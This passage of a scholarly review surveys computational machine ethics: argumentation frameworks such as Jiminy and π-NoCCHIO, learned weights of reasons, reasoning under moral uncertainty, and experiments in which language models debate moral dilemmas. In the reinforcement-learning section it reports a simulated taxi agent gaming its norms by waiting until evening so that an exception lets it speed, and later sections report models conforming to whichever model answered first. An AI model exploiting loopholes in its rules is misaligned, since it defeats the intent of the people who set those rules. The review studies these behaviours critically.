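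The ranking therefore determines the outcome, and Liao and colleagues take it as given. They expect certification authorities to supply such rankings before a device goes on sale, though users might set their own for devices that can do little harm. They acknowledge that choosing the ranking may take another layer of argument.

### Three steps to a recommendation

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) drops the fixed ranking. When the stakeholders' recommendations conflict, the new system takes up to three steps. It first pools the arguments that each stakeholder's norms support and checks which arguments defeat others. If a conflict remains, it combines the norms themselves, so that a single argument can use norms from several stakeholders. If that also fails, it applies rules that give one stakeholder priority over another in particular circumstances.

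Their example is a smart speaker that has recorded evidence of a grave danger to society. The stakeholders supply six norms:

- **The law.** The manufacturer's device should comply with the law. A company doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation.
- **The user.** A device that collects data should protect its users' privacy. A device that learns of a grave danger should report it.
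- **The manufacturer.** When there is a danger, the device should collect data without asking permission. Being registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

Taken separately, the three sets of norms recommend complying with the law, protecting privacy and collecting data. (The user's norm about privacy defeats their norm about reporting.) The example treats any two of these recommendations as incompatible.

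| Step | Sets of obligations that remain |
|---|---|
| Pool the arguments | collect data and report the danger; *or* protect privacy |
| Combine the norms | comply with the law, report the danger and comply with the GDPR; *or* collect data and report the danger; *or* protect privacy and comply with the GDPR |
| Apply priorities | comply with the law, report the danger and comply with the GDPR |

Combining the norms makes the conflict worse here. The manufacturer's norm about registration and the law's norm about doing business together produce a new argument for complying with the GDPR, which raises the number of possible recommendations from two to three. Combining the norms resolves the conflict in a variant where the law permits businesses not to protect privacy, instead of requiring them to comply with the GDPR. A permission defeats an obligation in this system, so the only remaining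 obligations are to comply with the law and report the danger.

In the original version, priority rules determine the outcome. They rank the law above the manufacturer whenever the device collects data. They rank the law above the user if there is a danger, and the user above the law otherwise. By our calculation, a speaker that has detected no danger should protect privacy and comply with the GDPR but has no obligation to comply with the law. This is strange, since the GDPR is a law that protects privacy. The problem comes from assuming that protecting privacy conflicts with complying with the law. The software can't correct this kind of mistake, because the designers specify which norms conflict.

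The record of attacks and defeats also explains the decision. If a user asks why the speaker reported the danger, it can answer that the only objection was privacy, and that the duty to comply with the law defeated it because the law takes priority when there is a danger. The user can then dispute a specific step. For example, the user might argue that the speaker mistook a film for a real conversation, or that the priority rule is wrong.

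### Arguing during training

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) raises three objections to Jiminy. Jiminy reasons while the machine is running, which takes a lot of computation. It evaluates acts before the machine performs them, so it can't learn from their consequences. It also stores the avatars in the device, where other people might read a company's secrets or alter the norms.

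Alcaraz therefore moves the argument into training. In reinforcement learning, a software agent tries out actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. In Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, the avatars argue after each action about whether each norm applied. If the agent violated a norm and the argument for that norm is in the grounded extension, it receives a penalty of −1, which the system records separately from the reward.

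For example, one norm forbids an autonomous taxi to stop on the road. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis are an exception, and the avatar for law enforcement replies that the exception lapses if there is a parking spot nearby. Suppose there is one, and a customer is waiting. After training, the taxi might have these estimates:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
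| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then takes the one with the highest reward. It therefore drives to the parking spot at 50 km/h. No reward is large enough to justify an avoidable violation. In a more flexible version, the designer sets how many extra violations the taxi may risk for a higher reward.

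Alcaraz tested the system on a simulated taxi in a grid of 100 squares, with norms against speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road. Training took two million steps, or about ten minutes. The taxi learned to avoid violations and scored 77 points, where the maximum without a violation was 79. In a second test, where waiting before the pickup carried no penalty, it earned the maximum of 140.5 with no violations. But it did so by waiting until evening to pick up its passenger, because the norms allowed speeding with a passenger in the evening, an exception meant for customers who were running late. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and devotes a chapter to ways of limiting it.

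The taxi minimises the number of violations it expects over time, so it may break a norm now to avoid breaking two later. Alcaraz counts this as an advantage over Jiminy, since an early violation is sometimes the only way to avoid a worse one. But a Kantian would also object, because this makes compliance with duties a value to promote, as the value template did.

### Learning weights from past cases

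Many moral reasons come in degrees, unlike norms such as the taxi's, which either apply or don't. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit try to learn the weights of reasons from cases with known verdicts. In their model, each reason counts for or against an option, and other facts can strengthen, weaken or cancel it.

In an example that illustrates the model, your mother has made you promise to eat a piece of cake, but your hungry niece, who stole a toy earlier today, is looking at it.

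| Reason | Weight |
|---|---|
| You promised to eat the cake | 2 for eating it |
| You would enjoy it | 2 for eating it |
| Your niece is hungry | 3 for giving it to her |
| She would enjoy it | 2 for giving it to her |
| She stole a toy | 3 against giving it to her |

Eating the cake scores 4 and giving it away scores 2, so you should eat it. Now suppose your mother releases you from the promise, which cancels that reason, and your niece regrets the theft, which reduces its weight from 3 to 1. Eating the cake now scores 2 and giving it away scores 4, so you should give it away. Either change alone would produce a tie and make both options permissible. In this model, two options can both be permissible only if they tie, because it doesn't use Tucker's separate justifying and requiring weights.

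To estimate the weights, Alcaraz and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. It starts with ten candidate sets of weights and scores each by how many known verdicts it reproduces. It then keeps the better sets, mixes them, changes some weights at random, and repeats this for 100 generations. They trained it on 200 cases and tested it on 300 others. With 50 considerations, it predicted the permissible options correctly in about 90% of the test cases, and with 100 considerations, in more than 80%. Accuracy stayed at about 90% or higher even when each training verdict had a 40% chance of being replaced with a random one.

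These figures are less impressive than they look. The cases were all synthetic, and a program had computed the "correct" verdicts from weights that the algorithm wasn't shown. When Alcaraz and colleagues gave every consideration the same weight, without any learning, they still got 62% to 73% of the verdicts right. Much of the accuracy therefore came from the description of each case, which specifies what counts as a reason and for which option. The algorithm takes this description as given, although it is what a utilitarian and a Kantian would argue about most. Random errors in the verdicts are also easier to overcome than shared ones. If the people who supply the verdicts share a prejudice, the algorithm will presumably learn it. Alcaraz and colleagues say that the method isn't ready for real use.

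A moral debate game by Jackson, Luck and Black (2023) builds on a different account of reasons, by the philosopher John Broome. If you ought to do something, there is an explanation of why, and Broome says that a reason, in one sense, is whatever provides that explanation. The explanation often involves weighing facts that favor the act against facts that oppose it, but it need not. This suits a debate between moral theories, because a player can ask why an act is wrong without assuming that the answer involves weighing. A Kantian can then explain the ban on using people without saying how many lives would outweigh it.

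### Looking back from each outcome

A machine often has to act without knowing what will result. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) uses a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson for such cases. The machine lists the possible outcomes of each act. For each outcome, it checks whether someone looking back from there could still defend the choice, given what they knew when they made it. It then looks for an act that they could defend in every outcome.

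In Hansson's example, you can have an apple or toss a coin. Heads wins a holiday in Hawaii, and tails wins nothing. If you toss the coin and lose, you can still defend your choice, because you had an even chance of something far better than an apple. If you take the apple, you have to admit that you passed up that chance, so you should toss the coin.

Multiplying utilities by probabilities would give the same answer, but you would first have to say how many apples a holiday is worth. Hansson doubts that such a number exists, since even 1,001 apples might not make the deal more appealing. Kolker and colleagues instead sort goods into classes and treat any gain in a higher class as greater than every gain in a lower one. A designer still has to decide how small a chance of the holiday would justify giving up a guaranteed apple.

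The procedure can use objections from more than one moral theory. The consequentialist theory compares the value of outcomes, while the deontological theory has a list of forbidden states. Suppose the list includes gambling. Then someone who tossed the coin can't defend that choice to a deontologist, even if they won, and someone who took the apple can't defend that choice to a consequentialist. If no act is defensible in every outcome, Hansson recommends the act most acceptable in its most probable outcomes. If the two theories count equally, this rule seems to produce a tie, because each act faces an objection in every outcome. The designer can give one theory precedence, but that settles the dispute before the machine considers the case.

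Kolker and colleagues implemented the procedure for an automated library, applying each theory separately and then both together. The footbridge case shows how uncertainty affects the two theories differently. If the man's body has a probability *q* of stopping the trolley, pushing him leads to 6 − 5*q* expected deaths, compared with 5 for standing still, so a consequentialist would push whenever *q* is above 0.2. If *q* is 0.5, someone who pushed him in vain could say that they expected 3.5 deaths instead of 5. That defense would not answer a Kantian, because the push uses the man whether or not it works.

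Uncertainty matters more to a Kantian when it is unclear whether an act will break a rule. Forbidding every act that carries some risk of a violation would rule out almost everything, so many people suggest forbidding only acts whose risk is above a threshold. Kolker and colleagues point out that if the threshold rises with the benefits of the act, the theory could turn into an elaborate form of utilitarianism.

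### Arguing, averaging and bargaining

A designer who isn't sure which moral theory is right could combine the theories' verdicts directly, without having the theories argue. Suppose the designer has a credence of 0.6 in theory A and 0.4 in theory B, meaning they think A is 60% likely to be right.

| | Credence | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Theory B | 0.4 | 0 | 5 |
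| Weighted average | | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The machine could follow the likelier theory, in which case it would choose the first option. Or it could choose the option with the highest average score, weighted by credence, which would be the second. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have defended this method. The first method ignores how much is at stake under the less likely theory. Averaging takes the stakes into account, but it lets an unlikely theory determine the choice if its scores are large enough. If the second option scored 1,000 under B, the machine would choose it even with a credence of 0.001 in B.

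Both methods treat the numbers as fixed, but an argument can change them. If B's defenders come to accept that the 5 should be a 1, the first option has the higher average, by 0.6 to 0.4. Any score below 1.5 would be enough. Getting the same result by changing the credences would require raising the credence in A from 0.6 to more than 0.83. In this example, it is probably easier to argue about how much is at stake than about which theory is true.

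It is unclear what would make 5 the right score, though. B's scores need to be on the same scale as A's, and the theories may not provide one. If the designer rescales them so that each theory gives its best option 1 and its worst 0, B's 5 becomes a 1 without any argument. Theories that only permit or forbid acts are even harder to include. Kolker and colleagues mention an earlier system, by Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman, in which moral theories vote. It had trouble comparing utilitarian scores with deontological verdicts. If forbidden acts scored minus infinity, the slightest credence in an absolute ban would be enough to rule out an act.

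The philosopher Nick Bostrom, working with Toby Ord, proposed a moral parliament. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain before they vote. A theory with 60 of 100 delegates could win every vote and would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the vote.

Suppose there is also a second decision, in which A scores the options 5 and 0 and B scores them 0 and 1. If the delegates make no deal, A's expected score over the two decisions is 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.6 points, and B's is 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.4. If A's delegates support B's choice in the first decision in return for B's support in the second, each theory gets 5 points on its own scale. The deal doesn't require comparing A's points with B's, but it does require a second decision, which the footbridge case doesn't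 have.

It makes sense to argue first, then average or bargain over any remaining disagreement. Averaging and bargaining would both carry over a factual mistake that a good opponent might have corrected, such as the belief that the man is heavy enough to stop the trolley. Jiminy follows a similar order, using priorities only when the arguments fail to settle the matter.

### Are the benefits worth the costs?

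Supporters say that these systems can explain their decisions, that people can challenge those decisions, and that designers can change one part of a system without rebuilding the rest. Jiminy has the best claim to explaining its decisions, since its explanation follows the reasoning that produced the recommendation. In Alcaraz's system, designers can remove the avatars after training to protect the stakeholders' secrets, and investigators can reconnect them after an accident to find out which norms applied. This shows what the taxi should have done, but it doesn't fully explain why the taxi did something else, because the taxi was acting on its learned estimates.

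People need to see the norms behind a decision before they can challenge it. Liao and colleagues make each stakeholder's norms public so that the others can examine them. Alcaraz warns that stakeholders will then hold back anything sensitive, and a manufacturer may well do so. Openness still seems to us more important than that risk when a device can call the police to someone's home.

The third benefit is only partial. A household can replace its own norms in Jiminy without changing the legal ones, but one extra argument can change the whole set of recommendations, as in the smart speaker example. Designers therefore have to test all the norms together after every change. In Alcaraz's system, an operator can switch some existing norms on or off after training, but adding a new norm requires retraining the agent.

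The first difficulty is writing the norms. In the smart home, the parents supply three norms and the child supplies one claim. A friend who was visiting that day supplies nothing, though the friend might also have to talk to the police. Liao and colleagues noted in 2019 that users who write their norms last, knowing everyone else's, may have an unfair advantage. Alcaraz's thesis includes an algorithm that learns exceptions to norms from records of behaviour. This saves work, but people's behaviour may not be a good guide to which exceptions are justified. Language models could also write arguments as cases arise, but nobody could check those arguments in advance.

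Someone must also set the priorities, which decided the outcome in both the smart-home and smart-speaker examples. One can reply that every machine has priorities, and that it is better to state them openly than to hide them in code. This is a good answer to people who want machines without priorities, but it doesn't address the objection that a manufacturer or certification authority has no right to set them. The contractualist framework compares the strength of each person's reasons instead of ranking the stakeholders, but someone still has to measure that strength.

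Computing time depends on the method. Each further step in Jiminy adds arguments or defeats, and the number of candidate extensions can grow exponentially. For self-driving cars, Liao and colleagues suggest starting with the simplest analysis and improving the recommendation until a deadline. Two cars with the same norms might then act differently if one has a slower processor. Grounded extensions are much quicker to compute, and Alcaraz reports an average of 6 milliseconds for 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks. But the grounded extension is often empty when moral arguments conflict, which is why Liao and colleagues used preferred extensions in their example.

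A broader objection is that formal ethics weakens human deliberation. People who rely on a machine's verdicts may get less practice making moral judgments themselves, a danger that the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. They may also come to think that a ranking or a score can answer moral questions. The parents in the smart home could have talked to their child and learned something that no sensor would detect, and that conversation will be harder after the police arrive.

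Defenders can reply that people deliberate when they write the norms, and that a family might never have discussed the question if the device hadn't required an answer. A clear explanation also gives people something definite to argue with. And some decisions leave no time for discussion. A car that has to brake or swerve will follow some rule, and if people don't debate that rule beforehand, an engineer will choose it alone.

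These replies are convincing for the car but less so for the house. Nothing in the cannabis case has to happen within seconds, and the house could alert only the parents and let them handle it. A designer worried about human deliberation could make this the default whenever the arguments conflict and there is time to talk. The house would then use its arguments to explain the disagreement to the parents and leave the decision to them.

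## What happens when language models argue for rival moral theories?

Jiminy needs people to write each stakeholder's norms in advance. A language model, a program that generates text in response to a prompt, can produce a Kantian or a utilitarian argument about a case that nobody prepared for. Two models can also debate the case in ordinary language. Their debates often end in agreement, but in recent experiments the result depended on which model answered first and on which ethical system the judge applied. Some researchers therefore make the models keep structured records of their positions, while others pass the models' arguments to software that applies formal rules such as Dung's.

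### What free text leaves out

In a formal dialogue game, software can check each move against the protocol and the players' commitments before accepting it. Debates between language models usually have much looser rules. A researcher gives each model a prompt with the question and instructions for arguing, shows it what the others have written, and asks for a reply. The only fixed rules may be which messages each model sees and when the debate stops.

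Suppose a model arguing for utilitarianism writes that the Kantian has a powerful point about using the man on the footbridge, but that saving five lives matters more. It is unclear whether the model has conceded that pushing him uses him merely as a means, and no rule would stop it from denying this in its next message. The model could also gradually abandon utilitarianism. A human player could too, but a formal protocol would record the change as a retraction.

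Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, object to giving every debate a fixed number of rounds, because doing so ignores the differences between inquiry, deliberation and negotiation and provides no principled reason to stop. They add that a majority vote, or a model acting as judge, can produce an answer without showing why the opposing claims were rejected.

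### A written record for each debater

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) restores some of this structure with a system called CHAL. Each model keeps a record of its position, with a thesis and numbered definitions, assumptions, evidence, claims, objections and open questions. Everything except the objections and open questions has a strength between 0 and 1. No claim may be stronger than the weakest item it depends on, so a successful attack on one assumption can weaken every claim that rests on it.

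The model chooses the strengths of the individual items, but software calculates the strength of the thesis. For *n* claims, the default formula is

thesis strength = average claim strength × *n*/(*n* + 1).

Three claims with strengths of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have an average of 0.7, so the thesis has a strength of 0.7 × 3/4 = 0.525. Adding a fourth claim of strength 0.7 raises this to 0.56, while adding one of strength 0.4 lowers it to 0.5. A new claim raises the thesis's strength only if the claim is stronger than the thesis. CHAL calculates which changes would raise the thesis's strength most, such as adding a claim or retracting the weakest one, and includes this advice in the prompt when a model revises its record.

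The formula rewards breadth, which is an odd standard for a moral theory. A thesis that rests on a single claim can't score above 0.5, even if the claim is certain. A utilitarian who derives everything from one principle could raise the score by stating that principle twice in different words. One claim of strength 0.8 gives a score of 0.4, while two such claims give 0.53. The formula doesn't penalise the repetition, though an opponent might notice it.

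In each round, every model challenges the records of the others. A challenge must identify the items it targets and attack a premise, a conclusion, or the step between them, which are the three kinds of attack in ASPIC+. The defender refutes the challenge, concedes it or defers it. A separate model, the adjudicator, then decides the exchange. If it upholds the challenge, the defender must weaken some part of its record. If it upholds the defence, the item gains 0.02, up to a total gain of 0.15. An unresolved exchange adds an open question.

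The record partly serves as a list of commitments. In one debate, a model had claimed that moral responsibility implies free will. Its opponent objected that people hold corporations responsible without supposing that they have free will. The model replied that it had meant only the kind of responsibility that makes someone deserve blame. The adjudicator upheld the challenge because neither the recorded claim nor its premises contained that restriction. The model could add the restriction when it next revised its record, but it couldn't defend the original claim as if the restriction were already there.

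### The judge's ethics and the winner

The adjudicator scores each side's logic and ethics separately, and the user decides how much each score counts. The user also chooses the ethical system, such as utilitarianism, a Kantian ethics of duty, virtue ethics or care ethics.

Giovannelli and Kent tested the effect of this choice by running ten debates under each of three settings, using OpenAI's o4-mini for the debaters and the adjudicator. The debaters argued over whether free will exists. One was an empiricist, who requires observational evidence, and the other was a supernaturalist, who also treats faith as a source of knowledge. Every debate began from the same two records and lasted five rounds. The winner was the debater with the better score for exchanges won and lost.

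| Adjudicator's standard | Won by empiricist | Won by supernaturalist | Exchanges unresolved | Final thesis strength (empiricist, supernaturalist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 8 | 2 | 7.8% | 0.46, 0.35 |
| Half logic, half Kantian ethics | 10 | 0 | 11.8% | 0.49, 0.37 |
| Kantian ethics only | 2 | 9 | 73.2% | 0.52, 0.52 |

(The wins in the last row add up to eleven, presumably because one debate was a tie.)

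Changing the adjudicator's standard changed which thesis usually won, but the reversal is weaker than it looks from the number of wins. When the adjudicator considered only ethics, the two theses finished equally strong, and it left almost three quarters of the exchanges unresolved because most of them raised no ethical issue.

The mixed setting shows more clearly how ethics can override evidence. In one exchange, the empiricist argued that brain activity determines people's choices. The supernaturalist objected that predicting a choice is different from causing it, and the empiricist cited experiments in which stimulating the brain changed people's decisions. The adjudicator accepted that these experiments answered the objection but still upheld the challenge, by 0.8 to 0.5, partly on the grounds that denying free will undermines human autonomy. In another exchange, the empiricist won on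 logic by 0.8 to 0.6 and lost on ethics by 0.3 to 0.5, so both sides averaged 0.55 and drew.

Bench-Capon ranked fact above every value to rule out this kind of wishful thinking. CHAL has no such rule, so a well-supported claim about the brain can lose because of its moral implications.

Neither debater represented a moral theory, so the experiment doesn't show how a Kantian adjudicator would treat a utilitarian. The adjudicator would probably favour a Kantian debater in the footbridge case, since it gives low marks to positions that treat people merely as means. Choosing the adjudicator's ethics would then largely settle the dispute between the theories before the debate began, much as choosing the choice function does in a dialogue about moral codes.

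Giovannelli and Kent see the configurable adjudicator as a way to make such commitments explicit and study their effects. This is better than relying on a judge with unstated values. They acknowledge, however, that setting the weight of ethics to zero doesn't remove the values a model learned in training. A cautious user could run the same debate under several ethical systems and keep only the conclusions that hold under all of them, much as Bench-Capon looked for arguments that every audience accepts.

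When a third debater joined, a phenomenologist who treats first-person experience as a basic source of knowledge, the final positions of all the debaters varied less from one run to the next. This makes the result more repeatable, but it could still be wrong.

### Does debate make answers more accurate?

CHAL is partly a response to a result about plain debate, which Giovannelli and Kent attribute to Hyeong Kyu Choi, Jerry Zhu and Sharon Li (2025). The result is that the models' beliefs follow a martingale, a process whose expected next value is the same as its current value. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6. A round of debate might raise this to 0.8 or lower it to 0.4, and if both are equally likely, the average is still 0.6. Further rounds can correct mistakes or introduce them, with no expected improvement. To do better, a debate needs some feature that shifts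 beliefs towards the truth.

Choi and colleagues attribute most of the apparent benefit of debate to majority voting. Voting can improve accuracy even if the models never argue. If three models each have a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 65% of the time. Models with similar training are likely to share errors, which reduces this benefit.

Giovannelli and Kent conclude that the real value of debate lies in questions without a definite answer key, where a better argument can in principle defeat any position. This conclusion doesn't follow from the result. If plain debate fails to improve answers researchers can check, it may also fail to improve answers they can't check, and the failure will be harder to notice. Debate may still help with moral questions by producing objections for people to evaluate.

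### Which model gives way?

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate who was to blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and were the ones that had divided commenters most. The models could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. Each debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds. The researchers instructed the models to look for the correct verdict and not to change their verdicts merely to reach agreement, but did not assign them moral theories.

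In the parallel version, the models answered at the same time and then saw each other's answers. Pairs of models agreed immediately on 53% to 66% of the dilemmas. The table gives the share of all dilemmas in which each model changed its first verdict.

| Pair | Changes by the first model | Changes by the second model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.6% | 41.2% |
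| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.1% | 33.3% |

When the models took turns instead, GPT-4.1's apparent stubbornness depended on whether it answered first. It agreed with Claude in the first round on nearly 90% of the dilemmas when Claude answered first, but on only about 40% when GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4.1 rarely gave up a verdict it had already stated, but it readily adopted one it saw before answering. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate that each time another model had already given a verdict in the same round, the odds that GPT-4.1 would give that verdict rose by a factor of 9.2. The factor was 5.2 for Gemini and almost exactly 1 for Claude, which means Claude was hardly affected.

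The order in which language models answer can affect their verdict on who is to blame for a family quarrel, though it shouldn't. Order also mattered in the game that Lebbink and colleagues designed, but there the effect follows from the rules for accepting beliefs, and a designer can generate the possible dialogues in advance. With language models, a designer has to run the debate in every order and compare the results. When order affects the outcome, agreement is a poor sign of success. When all three models took turns, they agreed on almost every dilemma, even though these were the posts in the sample that people had disagreed about most.

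Changing the prompt had a limited effect. When prompted to value agreement as much as correctness, the models changed their verdicts more often but didn't agree more often. When prompted to convince their opponents, they changed their verdicts less often and agreed less.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also studied the models' reasons by having another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label up to five values in each message. GPT-4.1 appealed more to personal autonomy and honest communication, while the others appealed more to empathy and dialogue. The overlap between the two models' values rose by 30% to 60% in parallel debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, and by 6% to 17% in those that stayed deadlocked.

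This differs from the case of the two colleagues who chose the same restaurant for different reasons. The models may have found reasons they could share, or a model that adopted its opponent's verdict may have just repeated the opponent's reasons for it. The labels are also rough. When a person labelled 100 of the messages, the average overlap between their labels and those from Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.53, where 1 would mean identical lists.

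DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely changed its verdict, like GPT-4.1, but showed no tendency to follow earlier speakers. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict most often, at 45%, yet still failed to reach agreement in 28% to 31% of dilemmas. The larger Llama 3.1 70B failed in 8% to 15%. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once, and they say that newer reasoning models have already made their three main models outdated. The exact figures may therefore not hold for current models, but a designer can repeat the comparison of speaking orders with any model.

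### Copies of one model

Debate can shift moral judgements even when all the participants are copies of the same model. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, asked six models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. The models were GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, QwQ, Qwen3 32B and Qwen2.5 32B. Each model first rated the dilemmas alone. Then two or three copies of it discussed them for six rounds and were told to work towards a consensus. Afterwards, each copy gave a final rating in private.

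The groups gave higher ratings than single models in personal dilemmas, such as pushing one person to save five. Across all models, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. It made no significant difference in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several. Gemma 3's ratings shifted most. GPT-4.1's shifted least, and the change was statistically significant only in groups of three.

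In a sample discussion, an enemy doctor orders a parent to hand over one of two children for fatal experiments, and threatens to take both if the parent refuses. The first copy rates handing over one child at 2. The ratings then rise to 3, 4 and 5 as the copies praise each other's points about duress, compassion and what one calls "moral resilience". Neither copy argues the opposite side. A Kantian opponent would have asked why duress makes the choice acceptable, when it might only excuse the parent.

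The result contrasts with the simulations by Murphy and colleagues, in which agents that started with the same arguments could agree only on acts they already accepted. Copies of a language model have the same training but don't produce every argument at once, so they can still influence one another. One copy's approval may encourage the next to go further.

Keshmirian and colleagues report a similar shift in groups of people, which they attribute to greater attention to consequences. They suggest that some models became more impartial and others less sensitive to moral rules, but this explanation is less secure. Their estimates for impartiality were lower in groups than alone for five of the six models, although they report an overall increase. Llama 3.3 groups also became more favourable to some choices with worse outcomes, which is hard to describe as utilitarian. Part of the shift might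 be greater leniency towards whatever the character in the story did, but leniency alone should have raised the ratings in impersonal dilemmas too.

Whatever the cause, a designer who replaces one model with a group of copies of it may get more utilitarian advice without a better argument for utilitarianism. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest adding dissenters and testing groups whose members start from different moral positions.

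### Does a model stay with its theory?

Giving each model a different theory would supply the missing opposition, as long as the models kept to their theories. Giovannelli and Kent describe an earlier system, the Heterogeneous Debate Engine, that assigns debaters to different ethical schools. It was designed for teaching and records how certain each debater is of various statements. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), by Jiarui Liu and colleagues, examines how personas, the characters that prompts assign to models, affect moral decisions and persuasion.

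The CHAL experiments show how an assigned view can fade during a debate. The prompts assigning the views worked fairly well at first. Giovannelli and Kent generated ten opening records on free will for each of twelve philosophical viewpoints and used software to compare their meanings. The records for most viewpoints formed distinct groups, but those for the empiricist, Bayesian, sceptic and nihilist overlapped.

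Under the logic-only adjudicator, however, the supernaturalist usually lost its claims about the soul in the early rounds and then turned to scientific evidence. Its record began with two pieces of evidence and ended with an average of 8.7. By the final round, a supernaturalist arguing from neuroscience was "philosophically unrecognizable from its opening position". The prompt permitted this by telling the models to use their viewpoint as a lens rather than as a set of conclusions to defend. That instruction makes sense for finding the most defensible belief about free will, but it makes the debate less informative about how well supernaturalism can answer its critics, because its advocate stopped defending it.

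A model speaking for Kant might likewise start counting lives when its other arguments failed. To prevent this, a designer could list the theory's central claims and rule that a player who retracts one loses the game. This would restore the rule of pure persuasion, but someone would have to decide which claims are central, and people may disagree about how many of classic utilitarianism's eleven claims a player can abandon.

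A model may also apply one theory inconsistently from case to case. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested three small models for this: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used four scenarios, including a lie to a mother with dementia and the funding of public libraries. For each scenario, they wrote three prompts each in the language of duty, utility and virtue. They then translated the answers into logic and looked for conflicts between answers to prompts of the same kind.

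| Language of the prompts | Conflicting pairs of answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 9 of 36 | 25% |
| Utility | 7 of 36 | 19% |
| Virtue | 3 of 36 | 8% |

Nokhiz and colleagues emphasise a conflict rate of up to 78%. That figure is for the duty prompts about the mother with dementia, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Across all scenarios and theories, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%.

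The models answered separate prompts rather than debating, and the prompts never told them to adopt a theory. The arguments in some prompts also conflicted. One was that lying to the mother violates a universal duty to tell the truth. Another was that telling her the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. A human Kantian might also hesitate between these arguments. The experiment therefore measures how easily wording sways a model more than fidelity to an assigned theory. Such sensitivity would still be a problem in a debate, where an opponent can choose the wording.

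### Passing the arguments to a solver

Counting contradictions requires translating ordinary language faithfully into logic, and the examples from Nokhiz and colleagues show how difficult that is. In one answer about the mother, the right choice depends on motivations and consequences. In another, it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues treat these answers as inconsistent because the two conditions have different meanings, but both answers could be true.

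In the library example, one answer called funding small branches "morally justifiable" and "morally correct". A second said that funding busy branches could also be morally justifiable. The translation turned the first answer into an obligation and the second into a permission for the opposite policy, and these contradict each other. If "morally correct" means only "permissible", there is no contradiction.

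The same difficulty affects a promising kind of hybrid system, in which a language model extracts arguments from text and a formal solver works out which to accept. Giovannelli and Kent mention two examples from 2025. LLM-ASPIC+ combines a language model with ASPIC+, and another system uses formal argumentation to check factual claims and explain the result. This division of labour is sensible because language models can handle ordinary speech, which formal systems cannot, and a solver applies the same definitions every time, regardless of who speaks first.

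Mirsky and colleagues point out that the solver's guarantees hold only if the extracted arguments are accurate and complete. Suppose a model has to extract the footbridge arguments for and against pushing (U and K) and the claim that the fall would not stop the trolley (F). It could produce at least three different frameworks.

| What the model extracts | Grounded extension |
|---|---|
| U and K attack each other, and F is missing | empty |
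| U and K attack each other, and F attacks U | {F, K} |
| U and K attack each other, and F attacks a premise that both rely on | {F} |

The solver gives the correct result for whatever framework it receives, so it can't detect that the model has extracted the wrong one. If a model identifies each of 20 attacks correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 right only about 36% of the time. Not every error changes the verdict, but a user can't tell from the verdict alone whether one did.

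Data from human debates suggest that extraction is hard for people too. In *EthiX*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil labelled 686 arguments from 22 ethical debates on the website Kialo. They used eight argument schemes, which are common patterns such as arguing from an example, an analogy, an expert's opinion or good consequences. Each scheme has its own critical questions, so the label determines how an opponent may reply.

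They say such labelling is difficult because theorists have not agreed on a single list of schemes and the work requires highly trained annotators. They also describe a study of Swedish newspaper editorials in which one annotator found twice as many schemes as another, and one annotator's most frequent scheme was another's least frequent. If trained people differ this much, there may be no single correct extraction for a model to match.

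Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues include an example from a debate about the trolley problem. A contributor wrote that even if the five people on the track have done terrible things, many people believe it is illegitimate to kill them. The researchers label this an argument from values, but it could also be an appeal to popular opinion, which isn't one of their eight schemes. An opponent would answer an argument from values by asking whether the value outweighs others, and an appeal to popular opinion by asking whether the many might be mistaken.

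As in Bezou-Vrakatseli's earlier example about abortion, annotators often have to supply a premise or conclusion that the speaker left out. In a moral dispute, the missing premise may be the principle the two sides disagree about. If someone says only that pushing the man would save five people, a model might add "the act with the best outcome is right" or the weaker "saving lives is a reason to act". A Kantian could accept the second and still refuse to push. A model that habitually adds the first would make ordinary speakers look like utilitarians.

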